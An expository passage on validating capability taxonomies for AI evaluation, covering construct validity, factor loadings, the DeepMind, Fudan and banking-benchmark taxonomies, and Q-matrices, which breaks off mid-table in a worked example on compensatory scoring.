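# Validating capability taxonomies for AI evaluation

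## Capability domains, tests and what it means for a domain to be valid

A capability taxonomy is a list of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or planning, that evaluators of AI systems use to sort their tests and report scores. Each ability on the list is a domain. A test, which AI researchers usually call a "benchmark", is a set of items (individual questions or tasks) that the evaluator scores together, and several tests make up a battery. Domain scores make results easier to read, since ten scores fit on one page and few people want to read two hundred test results. But a reader who sees "reasoning: 85%" will take it as a fact about the model in general, when the evaluator observed only answers to particular questions.

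Suppose a language model gets 85% of the items right on a mathematics test, and the evaluator writes that it can reason. The 85% is the score, a fact about those items under those testing conditions. The ability is something the evaluator infers from the score, both to explain it and to predict how the model will do on other questions. "Reasoning" is the domain label, and the evaluator could have filed the same test under "mathematics" or "problem solving" without changing any of the answers. The label still affects what readers expect of the model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people understand such words as they would if the words described a person, and a person who reasons well ought to cope with both a maths problem and a complicated legal case.

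A test's score, the ability it measures and the label it is given can each be a separate source of error, and there is reason to worry about all three with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses it as a worked example. The score is suspect because models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. The ability is unclear because GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a wrong answer could come from either. It could also come from bad arithmetic, which is why the creators gave their own model a calculator. As for the label, *Measuring what Matters* judges GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but its validity less clear when people interpret it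 as a test of "logical reasoning".

The further a claim goes beyond a test score, the more evidence an evaluator needs to support it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions that might be drawn when a system accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One is that the system can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, and the other is that it has reached expert human level in mathematical reasoning. An evaluator can check the first claim directly by giving the system problems from a textbook, but can't check the second this way because mathematical reasoning can't be observed directly.

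### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's publisher should investigate before releasing it, and found that existing notions of validity did not fit tests of attributes such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, describes the kind of validity that was missing. It defines a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. For AI evaluation, it is enough to define a construct as a property that people cannot observe directly and infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct.

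Their example, with invented numbers, shows how the evidence accumulates. A questionnaire correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a tester tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1; at 0 the two quantities have no linear relation, and at 1 they rise together along a straight line.) If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is all the evidence needed. If the tester claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations have to be considered. For instance, it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester therefore looks further and finds that the questionnaire correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero results matter as much as the high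 ones because they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

This procedure rests on Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct such as "anxiety" gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of lawlike statements that connect it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. An evaluator who uses "reasoning" as a domain without stating what it should and should not correlate with has said very little that anyone could check. Freiesleben therefore wants AI researchers to write down the network before they write the test. In the human literature Freiesleben starts from, reasoning should rise with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence.

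The question of whether a test is valid is therefore slightly confused unless it specifies an inference. As Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The 85% in the opening case could be good evidence about next year's maths exam and close to no evidence about legal argument.

### The kinds of evidence for a construct

Content evidence concerns whether a test's items cover the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score. A test of "tool use" by AI agents has a content problem if it counts successful calls to other software and ignores everything else an agent does with tools (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*). Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct, as when models that do well on one mathematics test also do well on another written independently by a different team. Discriminant evidence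 is weaker agreement with tests of other constructs, as when scores on the two mathematics tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a history test. Criterion evidence relates the score to a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test. For example, if a company uses reasoning scores to pick a model for filling in tax forms, models with higher scores should fill in the forms more accurately.

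Content gaps can be very large. Caban cites a mapping of 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance, while no questions concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Good content is not enough to make a domain valid, because a model can answer every item from memory even when experts agree that they all look like reasoning problems.

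Criterion evidence, by contrast, can be strong even when nobody knows what the test measures. Salaudeen and colleagues note that if olympiad accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on textbook linear algebra, people can use it for that purpose without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. But the criterion can be a worse measure than the test. Cronbach and Meehl's example is Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first took seriously because children's scores agreed with their teachers' judgments. A few decades later, psychologists would trust the scale over three teachers who complained that a child who scored 135 was stupid.

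*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) makes the classic case for requiring discriminant evidence. It argues that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. The standard example is a test of "social intelligence" that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while its sense-of-humour part correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Although social intelligence had a name and a test, the scores gave no sign that it was a separate dimension.

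AI researchers often publish benchmarks without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena.

### The measurement equation

Convergent and discriminant evidence both have a compact mathematical form, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies to AI benchmarks:

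x = Lf + e

For one model, x is the column of its scores on p tests. The column f holds its levels of k underlying abilities, with k smaller than p. L is a table with a row for each test and a column for each ability, and each number in it is a loading: how strongly that test's score depends on that ability. Whatever the abilities leave unexplained goes into e, the error, which includes oddities of a particular test as well as plain luck. With two abilities, the line for test 1 is

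x₁ = L₁₁f₁ + L₁₂f₂ + e₁

or in words: the score on test 1 is its loading on ability 1 times the model's level of ability 1, plus the same product for ability 2, plus error. The evaluator sees only x. Everything on the right-hand side is an estimate, and getting one requires scores from many models, because the information lies in how the scores vary together from model to model.

A claim about a domain is now a claim about L. If tests a and b both measure mathematics and test d does not, then a and b should have positive loadings on the mathematics ability (convergent), and d's loading on it should be smaller than both (discriminant). A test that depends on an ability other than the intended one has a cross-loading. Cronbach and Meehl describe what amounts to a cross-loading in a mathematics test. A tester watches students work through the test, finds that many errors come from misreading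 the question, and has to reconsider what a low score means.

### A worked example with three tests

Suppose a few hundred models take two mathematics tests and one history test, and we rescale each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the mathematics tests correlate with each other at 0.8, and each correlates with the history test at 0.4.

Two unrelated abilities are enough to produce these correlations. All three tests load at 0.63 on a general ability, and only the two mathematics tests load on a mathematical ability, also at 0.63. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each ability they share, summed over those abilities. This gives 0.63² + 0.63², or about 0.8, for the two mathematics tests, and 0.63², or about 0.4, for a mathematics test and the history test. Half of the correlation between the mathematics tests therefore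 comes from an ability that the history test doesn't measure, which supports a mathematics domain.

Suppose instead that all three correlations are 0.8. A single ability with a loading of 0.89 on every test reproduces them, since 0.89² is about 0.8, leaving nothing for a separate mathematical ability to explain. The evaluator can still report a "mathematics" score, but these correlations provide no evidence that it measures anything a history test would miss. Kearns makes the same point about two real mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If they correlate with each other no more strongly than with tests of geography or history trivia, they are evidence of general "benchmark performance" (a general factor, in statistical terms) and not of anything mathematical.

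The encouraging version of the example is weaker than it looks, however, because with only three tests, a single ability can also produce correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. This happens if the mathematics tests load on it at 0.89 and the history test at 0.45. In that case there is no mathematics domain, and the history test measures the general ability poorly, perhaps because its questions are ambiguous or its answer key is bad. A second history test would help to decide between these explanations. If the two history tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and still at 0.4 with the mathematics tests, one ability can't explain the correlations, because loadings high enough to give 0.8 within each pair would also give 0.8 between the pairs. This is a good reason to include at least two tests per domain in a battery.

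Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a format. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and the method often has the larger effect on scores. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst measured in an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as either measure correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger measured in the wheel and hunger measured in a different apparatus correlated at only 0.48. If both mathematics tests are multiple-choice and the history test asks for essays, some of the 0.8 correlation between the mathematics tests may come from their shared format.

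Uniformly high correlations fail to support a separate mathematics domain without refuting it. Two distinct abilities would produce the same correlations if they happened to rise together in every model in the sample.

### Filing system or empirical claim

An evaluator who publishes a taxonomy may intend it as a filing system, with headings that help readers find things. Such a taxonomy should be criticized on practical grounds, such as that two headings overlap, a test fits nowhere, or colleagues file the same test in different places. No pattern of scores could show it to be false.

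The evaluator may instead mean that the domains are distinct abilities. If so, tests within a domain should agree with each other more than with tests outside it, changing one ability should affect scores on its own tests much more than scores on the others, and a domain's score should help predict things that the other scores don't. Any of these predictions could prove false. Cronbach and Meehl made much the same distinction about the factors that statisticians extract from test scores. One can treat factors as a "working reference frame", placed wherever is convenient, or as "real dimensions", which carries a substantial burden of proof. An evaluator takes on that burden by telling a customer that a model is strong in reasoning but weak in planning and therefore should not run the warehouse, even if the documentation never states that the domains are distinct abilities.

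The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models. Researchers who study the models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about a particular place, and nothing yet that robustly corresponds to "reasoning". Freiesleben would accept scores that fit the network of expected relations. Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however large, and that seems right if the aim is proof. But Freiesleben reasonably replies that if the causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so getting the correlations wrong is evidence against a taxonomy on either view.

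In practice, an evaluator can easily explain away a failed prediction. Cronbach and Meehl observe that the investigator can conclude that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the theory around the construct is wrong, or that the study was a bad one. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still working out how to design them. That is reasonable, but an evaluator who blames the benchmarks every time will never give up a domain. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who revises the test or the theory to check the revision against new data. An evaluator can also fall back on saying that the headings were only for convenience, which is reasonable if the evaluator also withdraws the advice about the warehouse.

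Six kinds of evidence bear on the empirical claim: arguments from the design of the taxonomy and its tests, expert review and rating of the items, correlations among scores, controlled experiments that change one ability or one task demand, prediction of success on new tasks, and results in real use.

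## How published taxonomies choose and define their domains

An evaluator can borrow a list of domains from the study of human minds or human jobs. Psychologists have spent decades dividing cognition into domains, which come with definitions and a large literature. Government agencies and industry bodies have catalogued what people do at work, which is closer to what most buyers of AI want to know about. Both kinds of list describe people, so the evaluator still has many decisions to make.

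### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set out to compare AI systems with people across the whole of human cognition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly a system that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. They think earlier efforts, such as a 2025 definition of AGI based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their list has eight basic "faculties" and two composite ones that require a system to use several faculties together.

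| Faculty | What the system does | Some abilities under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in and processes sensory information | Recognising objects, understanding speech and text |
| Generation | Produces outputs | Writing, speech, motor control, tool use |
| Attention | Focuses on particular information | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Acquires knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning by watching others |
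| Memory | Keeps track of information over time | Facts, past events, intended actions |
| Reasoning | Draws valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knows and monitors its own cognition | Judging confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directs behaviour toward goals | Planning, inhibition, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finds solutions to problems in a given field | Mathematical problems, algorithms, intuitive physics |
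| Social cognition (composite) | Interprets social information and responds to it | Theory of mind, negotiation, persuasion |

Burnell and colleagues define the faculties by what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Research on human memory, for example, is mostly about mechanisms in the brain, such as short-term and long-term memory, and an AI system may have nothing like them. So they consider only how much information a system can keep track of, for how long, and how accurately. An evaluator can measure this in a person or in a language model that saves its notes in a file.

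They don't always follow this rule. Under reasoning, they add that, typically, "automatic pattern matching would not be considered reasoning", but pattern matching is a way of arriving at an answer rather than an accomplishment. Suppose two systems give identical answers to every deduction problem, one by working through the logic and the other by matching each problem to similar ones it has seen. An evaluator who looked only at accomplishments would have to give them the same reasoning score. To score them differently, the evaluator would need either problems on which the two methods give different answers or some information about the systems' internals.

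The list also deliberately omits response speed and creativity. Response speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it for every faculty rather than making it a faculty of its own. They leave out creativity because they doubt that anyone can isolate it objectively, but the taxonomy does include cognitive flexibility and world knowledge, which contribute to it.

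#### Drawing the boundaries

Learning and memory are hard to separate because a test of either usually involves both. Burnell and colleagues define learning as the acquisition of knowledge and memory as its maintenance. A system that can recall what it already knew but can't update it has failed at learning, while a system that learned something and later lost it has failed at memory. To apply the distinction, an evaluator needs at least two measurements. If a model reads a new rule on Monday and gets it wrong on Friday, the evaluator can't tell which faculty failed unless they also tested the model on Monday.

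Even two measurements may not be enough for current language models. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that many of these models learn only during training or from the text they are given. If the rule is still in that text on Friday, a wrong answer might be better described as a failure to find the rule, which sounds more like a failure of attention. Search tools cause a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, but they point out that a history quiz stops measuring memory once the system can look up answers online.

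The boundary between attention and the executive functions is more of a judgment call. Selective attention, the ability to focus on what matters for the current goal, is in the attention faculty, though Burnell and colleagues note that it is "often considered an executive function". Several abilities in one faculty therefore closely resemble abilities in the other. For example, ignoring a distracting sight or sound belongs to attention, while suppressing a habitual response belongs to executive functions. If an evaluator changes one word in a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong, and the model still gives that answer, it may have missed the changed word, or it may have registered the word but failed to suppress the familiar response. The score is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to decide which faculty the error reflects.

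This taxonomy also classes working memory, the ability to manipulate information internally while pursuing a goal, as an executive function, on the grounds that it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. That is a sensible reason to keep it out of memory, but it is an equally good reason to call it composite, and executive functions are not one of the taxonomy's two composite faculties. "Basic" therefore can't mean that an ability works without the others, and Burnell and colleagues say that the basic faculties overlap and build on one another.

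Text perception is the clearest case of an ability that had to be added to a list made for people. People take in text through another sense, usually by seeing it or touching braille, while a language model receives it directly as chunks of characters converted into numbers. Burnell and colleagues therefore make text perception a separate part of perception, alongside vision and hearing. Their minimum standard is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They admit that, because humans have no equivalent ability, it is unclear how text perception should count toward a judgment about AGI.

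Because of these choices, language has no heading of its own. Understanding a sentence falls under perception, producing one under generation, picking up a new language under learning, and the number of languages a system knows under memory. Mathematics appears under two headings. Reasoning includes "mathematical reasoning", which covers arithmetic and algebra, and problem solving includes "mathematical problem solving", which means applying mathematical techniques to problems. An evaluator could therefore put GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, under either one.

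Burnell and colleagues present the ten faculties as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that can't plan would struggle with long, multi-step tasks. But they concede that "empirical work is still needed to demonstrate these relationships", and many of the tests needed for that work were still missing in March 2026. That month, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where they saw the largest gap in testing.

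### Fudan University's construction procedure

Burnell and colleagues cite research behind each of their ten faculties but do not set out a procedure for choosing them. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) describe the four-phase procedure they used at Fudan University to arrive at 14 domains and 91 subskills.

Fang and colleagues began by collecting abilities that recur in major textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched an academic database for influential theories and assessments from the previous 50 years, and the team used the results to refine the definitions. Next, the team kept, merged or dropped each candidate according to whether it was conceptually distinct, whether it mattered for language models and what role it played. Finally, they rewrote the definitions in terms of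 observable model behaviour and produced a codebook for labelling research papers. Engineers also use words such as "attention" and "memory" for parts of a computer system, so the codebook includes rules against counting a paper on faster memory caches, for example, as one about the ability to remember.

The domains form three layers:

- **Primitive:** perception, attention, memory.
- **Constructed:** language-semantic competence (literal meaning), language-pragmatic competence (meaning that depends on context), reasoning, emotion, theory of mind.
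- **Integrative:** metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity and innovation, cultural competence, moral reasoning.

Fang and colleagues assigned each ability to a layer based on how early it develops in children and which other abilities it supports. Babies show attention and memory, for instance, while performance on difficult planning problems keeps improving into early adulthood. The second criterion is functional support, where ability A supports ability B if doing B typically draws on A. Moral reasoning draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, because judging an act often requires knowing what the person intended. When the two criteria conflicted, Fang and colleagues gave more weight to functional support.

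Unlike Burnell and colleagues, they include moral reasoning and cultural competence as domains because people use language models in settings where norms and cultures matter. That is a good reason to test both, but it is not evidence that either is a distinct ability.

Some subskill definitions still read as though they were about people. Fang and colleagues explain that perception in their taxonomy does not refer to biological sensing, yet its first subskill is the conversion of physical inputs into "neural activity". One subskill of cultural competence involves adapting to a client's values "without diluting clinical or professional integrity", which makes sense for a nurse but is harder to score in a chatbot. They say to label such abilities only by observable outputs or functional equivalents, which helps but leaves each evaluator to work out what the equivalent is.

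The observation that Fang and colleagues start from is also in some tension with their layers. Language models can do well on difficult knowledge and reasoning tests while failing at counting or simple symbol manipulation, a pattern they call "ability inversion". In a person, one would expect weak basic abilities to limit the advanced abilities that depend on them. If this doesn't happen in a language model, its advanced abilities may not depend on the basic ones in the way a person's do, or its high scores may overstate its advanced abilities. Fang and colleagues treat the layers as hypotheses, and write that their construction process "does not independently validate its proposed dependency relations". To test a relation, they suggest training a model on a lower-layer ability and checking whether the higher-layer ability improves, while ruling out simpler explanations such as a shared test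 format.

#### Mapping 15,934 papers

Fang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to recent research to show that people could use it. They screened 31,505 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and kept the 15,934 that were centrally about language models. Three language models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) independently labelled each paper with the domains it studied. A fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, decided the labels for the 8,583 screened papers where a majority vote was not good enough. A domain counted as a direct target only if it was central to the paper and backed by, for example, a dedicated task or experiment.

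Two cognitive scientists also labelled a sample of 50 papers and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests trained people can apply the labels fairly consistently. The kappa doesn't measure how often the language models chose the same labels as the experts.

Research was concentrated in a few domains. Language-semantic competence was a direct target in 22.3% of papers, reasoning in 21.3%, planning and decision-making in 13.5%, and perception in 12.3%. Six domains, including emotion and moral reasoning, each appeared in fewer than 2%.

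The papers were also heavily concentrated within domains. Of the 722 papers on attention, 99.3% studied selective attention and only 9.0% studied orienting, the ability to turn toward a new location or stimulus. All 100 papers on moral reasoning studied moral judgment, and 11 studied whether a model acts on its judgments. An "attention" score built from this literature would mostly measure selective attention. Caban found the same kind of content gap in tests of tool use.

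Fang and colleagues also counted how often two domains were direct targets of the same paper. They compare this count with the one expected if the domains were unrelated, and call the ratio "lift":

lift = (papers on both × all papers) / (papers on A × papers on B)

Theory of mind was a target in 114 papers and social reasoning in 281, so about two papers would target both by chance (114 × 281 / 15,934). In fact, 62 did, giving a lift of 30.84, the highest of any pair that shared at least 20 papers.

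Lift can only get this high when both domains are rare, so the figure makes the overlap look stronger than it is. Reasoning and language-semantic competence have a lift of 2.47, but they are so common that their lift could not exceed about 4.5 even if every reasoning paper also targeted language-semantic competence. 55% of reasoning papers also targeted language-semantic competence, and 54% of theory of mind papers also targeted social reasoning, so by this measure the two pairs overlap about equally.

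Some of the overlap between theory of mind and social reasoning also comes from the codebook, which includes taking another person's perspective and understanding others' beliefs under theory of mind, and inferring another person's perspective and reasoning about beliefs about beliefs under social reasoning. A paper that tests whether a model can tell what someone else knows could easily be given both labels. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by putting theory of mind inside social cognition.

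Fang and colleagues permit the overlap. They write that the domains are "not intended to form a mutually exclusive partition of cognition", and that the counts show which abilities researchers study together, but not that one depends on the other. An evaluator can still use a high lift to identify where two headings may be one ability, and therefore where discriminant evidence from models' scores would be most valuable.

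### Work activities and banking domains

A bank choosing a model wants to know whether it can help with payments or compliance, and may not care whether its weakness is in attention or executive functions. Hudson (2026), who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, starts from that need in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. The paper sorts 452 public benchmarks under 41 work activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The activities then feed into 38 business domains from the Banking Industry Architecture Network's standard map of banking.

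The scores, for 288 models, come from results that others have already published. Within each activity, Hudson compares every pair of models on every benchmark that both have taken. The model with the higher score wins, and its rating goes up by an amount that depends on its opponent's rating, as in the Elo system for chess players. The benchmark's weight also matters:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

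Discrimination is how much the scores of the best recent models still differ, coverage is the share of recent models that have a score, and recency is how new those models are. By default, a business domain's score is the unweighted average of the model's ratings on the activities assigned to that domain.

The headings come from outside bodies, so other people can sort the same benchmarks under them and compare results with Hudson's. The catalogue also makes gaps easy to see. Seventeen of the 41 activities, including coaching others and resolving conflicts, have no benchmark. Grouping existing benchmarks by similarity would not have revealed these gaps, because it creates headings only for what the benchmarks already cover.

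However, the outside bodies supply only the headings, and Hudson had to decide which benchmarks go under each one. The 452 benchmarks are assigned to headings 1,750 times, or almost four times each, and Hudson makes no correction for counting a benchmark more than once. "Processing Information" has 328 benchmarks and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" has 303, so at least 179 must be in both. If models' ratings on these two activities rise and fall together, that may be only because the ratings share benchmark results.

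Two of the banking domains, Trade Banking and Wholesale Trading, each depend only on the activity "Analyzing Data or Information", so every model gets the same score on both.

Some assignments are odd. "Assisting and Caring for Others" sensibly includes HealthBench, a test of health conversations, but it also includes WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

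Hudson compared rankings under four versions of the weighting formula and found that they correlated at more than 0.90. This suggests that the rankings depend little on the formula, but all four versions assigned the benchmarks to the same headings, so the comparison doesn't test whether those assignments are right. Hudson calls the assignments a "candidate mapping but not a validated ground truth", and recommends using the scores to make a shortlist of models and then testing those models on the actual job.

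Catalogues of human work can also leave out core capacities that all adults share. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, raise this objection to O*NET's list of skills, which they say covers what sets one working adult apart from another. An employer can assume that an accountant, but not an AI system, will recognise the objects on a desk. The researchers therefore chose 18 capabilities from psychometrics and cognitive science, and used the method of an earlier set of scales, ADeLe, to rate how much of each capability a test item requires. Their objection applies less to Hudson's taxonomy, which uses O*NET's activities instead of its skills and includes some fairly basic ones, such as "Identifying Objects, Actions, and Events".

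### Planning, factual knowledge and attention compared

The three taxonomies give different homes to some very ordinary abilities.

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Hudson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Part of executive functions, a basic faculty | An integrative domain, together with decision-making | The planning activity has no benchmarks; a planning benchmark is under three other activities |
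| Factual knowledge | Part of memory | No general heading | A factual-recall benchmark is under four activities, none of them the one for using knowledge |
| Attention | A basic faculty | A primitive domain | No heading |

The two cognitive taxonomies both treat attention as a foundation and include selective and sustained attention. Their agreement is weak evidence that attention is a distinct ability in AI systems, because both teams drew on the same tradition of research on people and would probably have agreed whether or not the category suits language models. Hudson's taxonomy lists tests that hide a fact in a long document under "Getting Information" and "Processing Information", though one could reasonably call them tests of selective attention.

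The cognitive taxonomies share a heading called "memory" but differ on whether it covers general factual knowledge. Burnell and colleagues include knowledge of facts, from common sense to law and medicine, and exclude working memory. Fang and colleagues include working memory and have no subskill for general factual knowledge, although knowledge of word meanings and of cultures appears in other domains. Working memory was the most common subskill in their survey, with 69.1% of the papers on memory. A model that knows many facts but keeps track of intermediate results poorly could therefore get a high memory score under the first taxonomy and a low one under the second for the same answers.

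SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows how differently the cognitive and work-based approaches can classify the same test. Burnell and colleagues cite a version of it as a useful test of world knowledge, which their taxonomy places under memory. Hudson puts SimpleQA under getting information, checking compliance with standards, making decisions and processing information, but not under "Updating and Using Relevant Knowledge", which sounds like the obvious place for it.

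The two cognitive taxonomies relate planning to problem solving in opposite ways. Burnell and colleagues treat planning as one of the basic abilities that problem solving relies on, while Fang and colleagues list problem solving as one of the 14 subskills of planning and decision-making. Hudson includes an activity called "Organizing, Planning, and Prioritizing Work" but assigns no benchmarks to it. A benchmark named "deep-planning" counts instead toward making decisions, processing information and working with computers.

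Hudson describes the taxonomy as a way of organising public evidence, and for this purpose the odd location of a planning test mainly makes it harder to find. The disagreement between the cognitive taxonomies matters more if their domains are supposed to be distinct abilities, because the taxonomies then predict different patterns of scores. If planning belongs with the executive functions, models that are good at it should also tend to be good at suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. If it belongs with decision-making, planning scores should correlate more strongly with scores on weighing evidence and choosing between options. An evaluator could find out which prediction is more accurate by running two good tests of each ability on enough models.

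## Why a test is given one primary domain, and when that breaks down

Hudson assigns each benchmark to almost four work activities on average, so one result can change several of a model's scores. Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate each faculty, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. An evaluator who follows this advice gives each test a primary domain, which is the one domain the test is meant to measure and the only one its score counts toward. The test will usually require other abilities too, but the evaluator tries to keep those demands easy enough that they rarely decide the result.

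### The case for a single label

The main argument for giving a test one primary domain is that it makes a low score easier to diagnose. Suppose a model does badly on a set of arithmetic word problems. If the wording is simple enough for every model in the study to understand, the model's developer can reasonably blame arithmetic and work on that, but if the wording is convoluted, the developer doesn't know whether to work on arithmetic or reading.

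A single label also avoids counting the same result twice. Suppose three tests have uncorrelated scores with equal variance across models, and an evaluator averages tests 1 and 2 into a "reading" score and tests 2 and 3 into an "arithmetic" score. The two domain scores will correlate at 0.5, only because both include test 2.

Giving each test a single label also allows domain scores to differ. Prunty and colleagues tested six AI systems on 19,535 items and recorded every capability that each item requires. Five of their eight capability dimensions, including language, factual memory and planning, each apply to more than 90% of the items. The systems' average accuracy on the items that require each of these five ranges only from 56.8% to 59.0%, because the five sets contain nearly the same items. The researchers found large differences when they accounted for how much of each capability an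 item demands. On their logarithmic scale, the systems averaged 5.59 for factual memory and 1.99 for planning. Distinct scores are therefore possible without single labels, but getting them this way requires a statistical model with its own assumptions.

### Simple structure and the Q-matrix

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone faced a similar problem in the 1930s. Thurstone's *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931) applies to people's test scores much the same equation that Kearns applies to AI benchmarks. But many tables of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, so the statistician needs another reason to prefer one. Thurstone preferred tables with "simple structure", which roughly means many zeros in the right places.

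The psychologists Revelle and Rocklin describe a strict version of simple structure, in which each item has a non-zero loading on "one and only one" factor. They consider simple structure helpful for interpreting factors, but not necessary. Thurstone's criteria were looser. In the mailing-list post *因子分析の単純構造(長文)*, Suzuki quotes the three from Thurstone's 1935 book. Each test should have a zero loading on at least one ability. Each ability should have zero loadings from at least as many tests as there are abilities. For any two abilities, at least that many tests should have a zero loading on one but not on the other.

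With ten abilities, a test could depend on nine of them and still have its required zero. Thurstone needed enough variety among the tests to tell any two abilities apart. Giving each test one primary domain is a simple way, though not the only way, to get that variety.

*The Objective Definition of Simple Structure in Linear Factor Analysis* (Tucker, 1955) adds that an objective definition depends on the study's design as well as on numerical criteria. It distinguishes studies that explore the data for factors from studies that try to confirm a structure. An evaluator who assigns primary domains before seeing any scores can run a confirmatory study, which could show that the assignments are wrong.

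Educational testers record which skills each test item requires in a table called a Q-matrix, which *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces to Tatsuoka's 1983 work. Each row is an item, each column is a skill, and a 1 marks a required skill. The equation with fractions below comes from *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025), which points out that a student needs both skills to solve it.

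| Item | Fractions | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Solve x/5 + 3/10 = 2x | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1/5 and 3/10 | 1 | 0 |
| Solve 2x = 6 | 0 | 1 |

Statistical models called cognitive diagnosis models combine this table with students' right and wrong answers to estimate each student's mastery of each skill. If an evaluator gives every item one primary domain, each row of the Q-matrix has a single 1. The equation with fractions would lose one of its 1s, and a student who can't add fractions might then appear bad at equations.

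The table has always been hard to build. Experts traditionally build it by hand and often disagree, as *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) notes. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is difficult to sustain for AI benchmarks, which can have tens of thousands of items and keep changing.

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks with one primary skill and a list of all the skills its solution requires, 2.9 on average. The researchers grouped the 13,276 different skill descriptions into 100 clusters. When they used only the primary skills, 43% of the clusters had fewer than ten items and ten clusters had none. When they used the full lists, no cluster was empty and the share with fewer than ten items fell to 36%.

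This is a good argument against single labels in a taxonomy with a hundred narrow headings, but ten broad domains wouldn't run out of items so easily. Many of the skills listed for an item also fell into the same cluster, so the average item ended up with only 1.5 of the 100 skills, and many items had just one even though the researchers allowed more.

### A word problem under two rules

A Q-matrix records which abilities an item requires but not how they combine. Suppose a word problem demands reading at level 1 and arithmetic at level 3. Model A has reading 4 and arithmetic 2, so it reads well but is a little weak at arithmetic. Model B has reading 0 and arithmetic 4. The margin on each ability is the model's level minus the item's demand, and a margin of m gives a chance of success of

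P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of −1 gives 27%.

One possible rule is that the weakest ability determines the result, so only the lowest margin matters. Psychometricians call this kind of rule non-compensatory. Another possible rule is compensatory, meaning that a strength can make up for a weakness, and in that case we might average the margins.

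| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading margin | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
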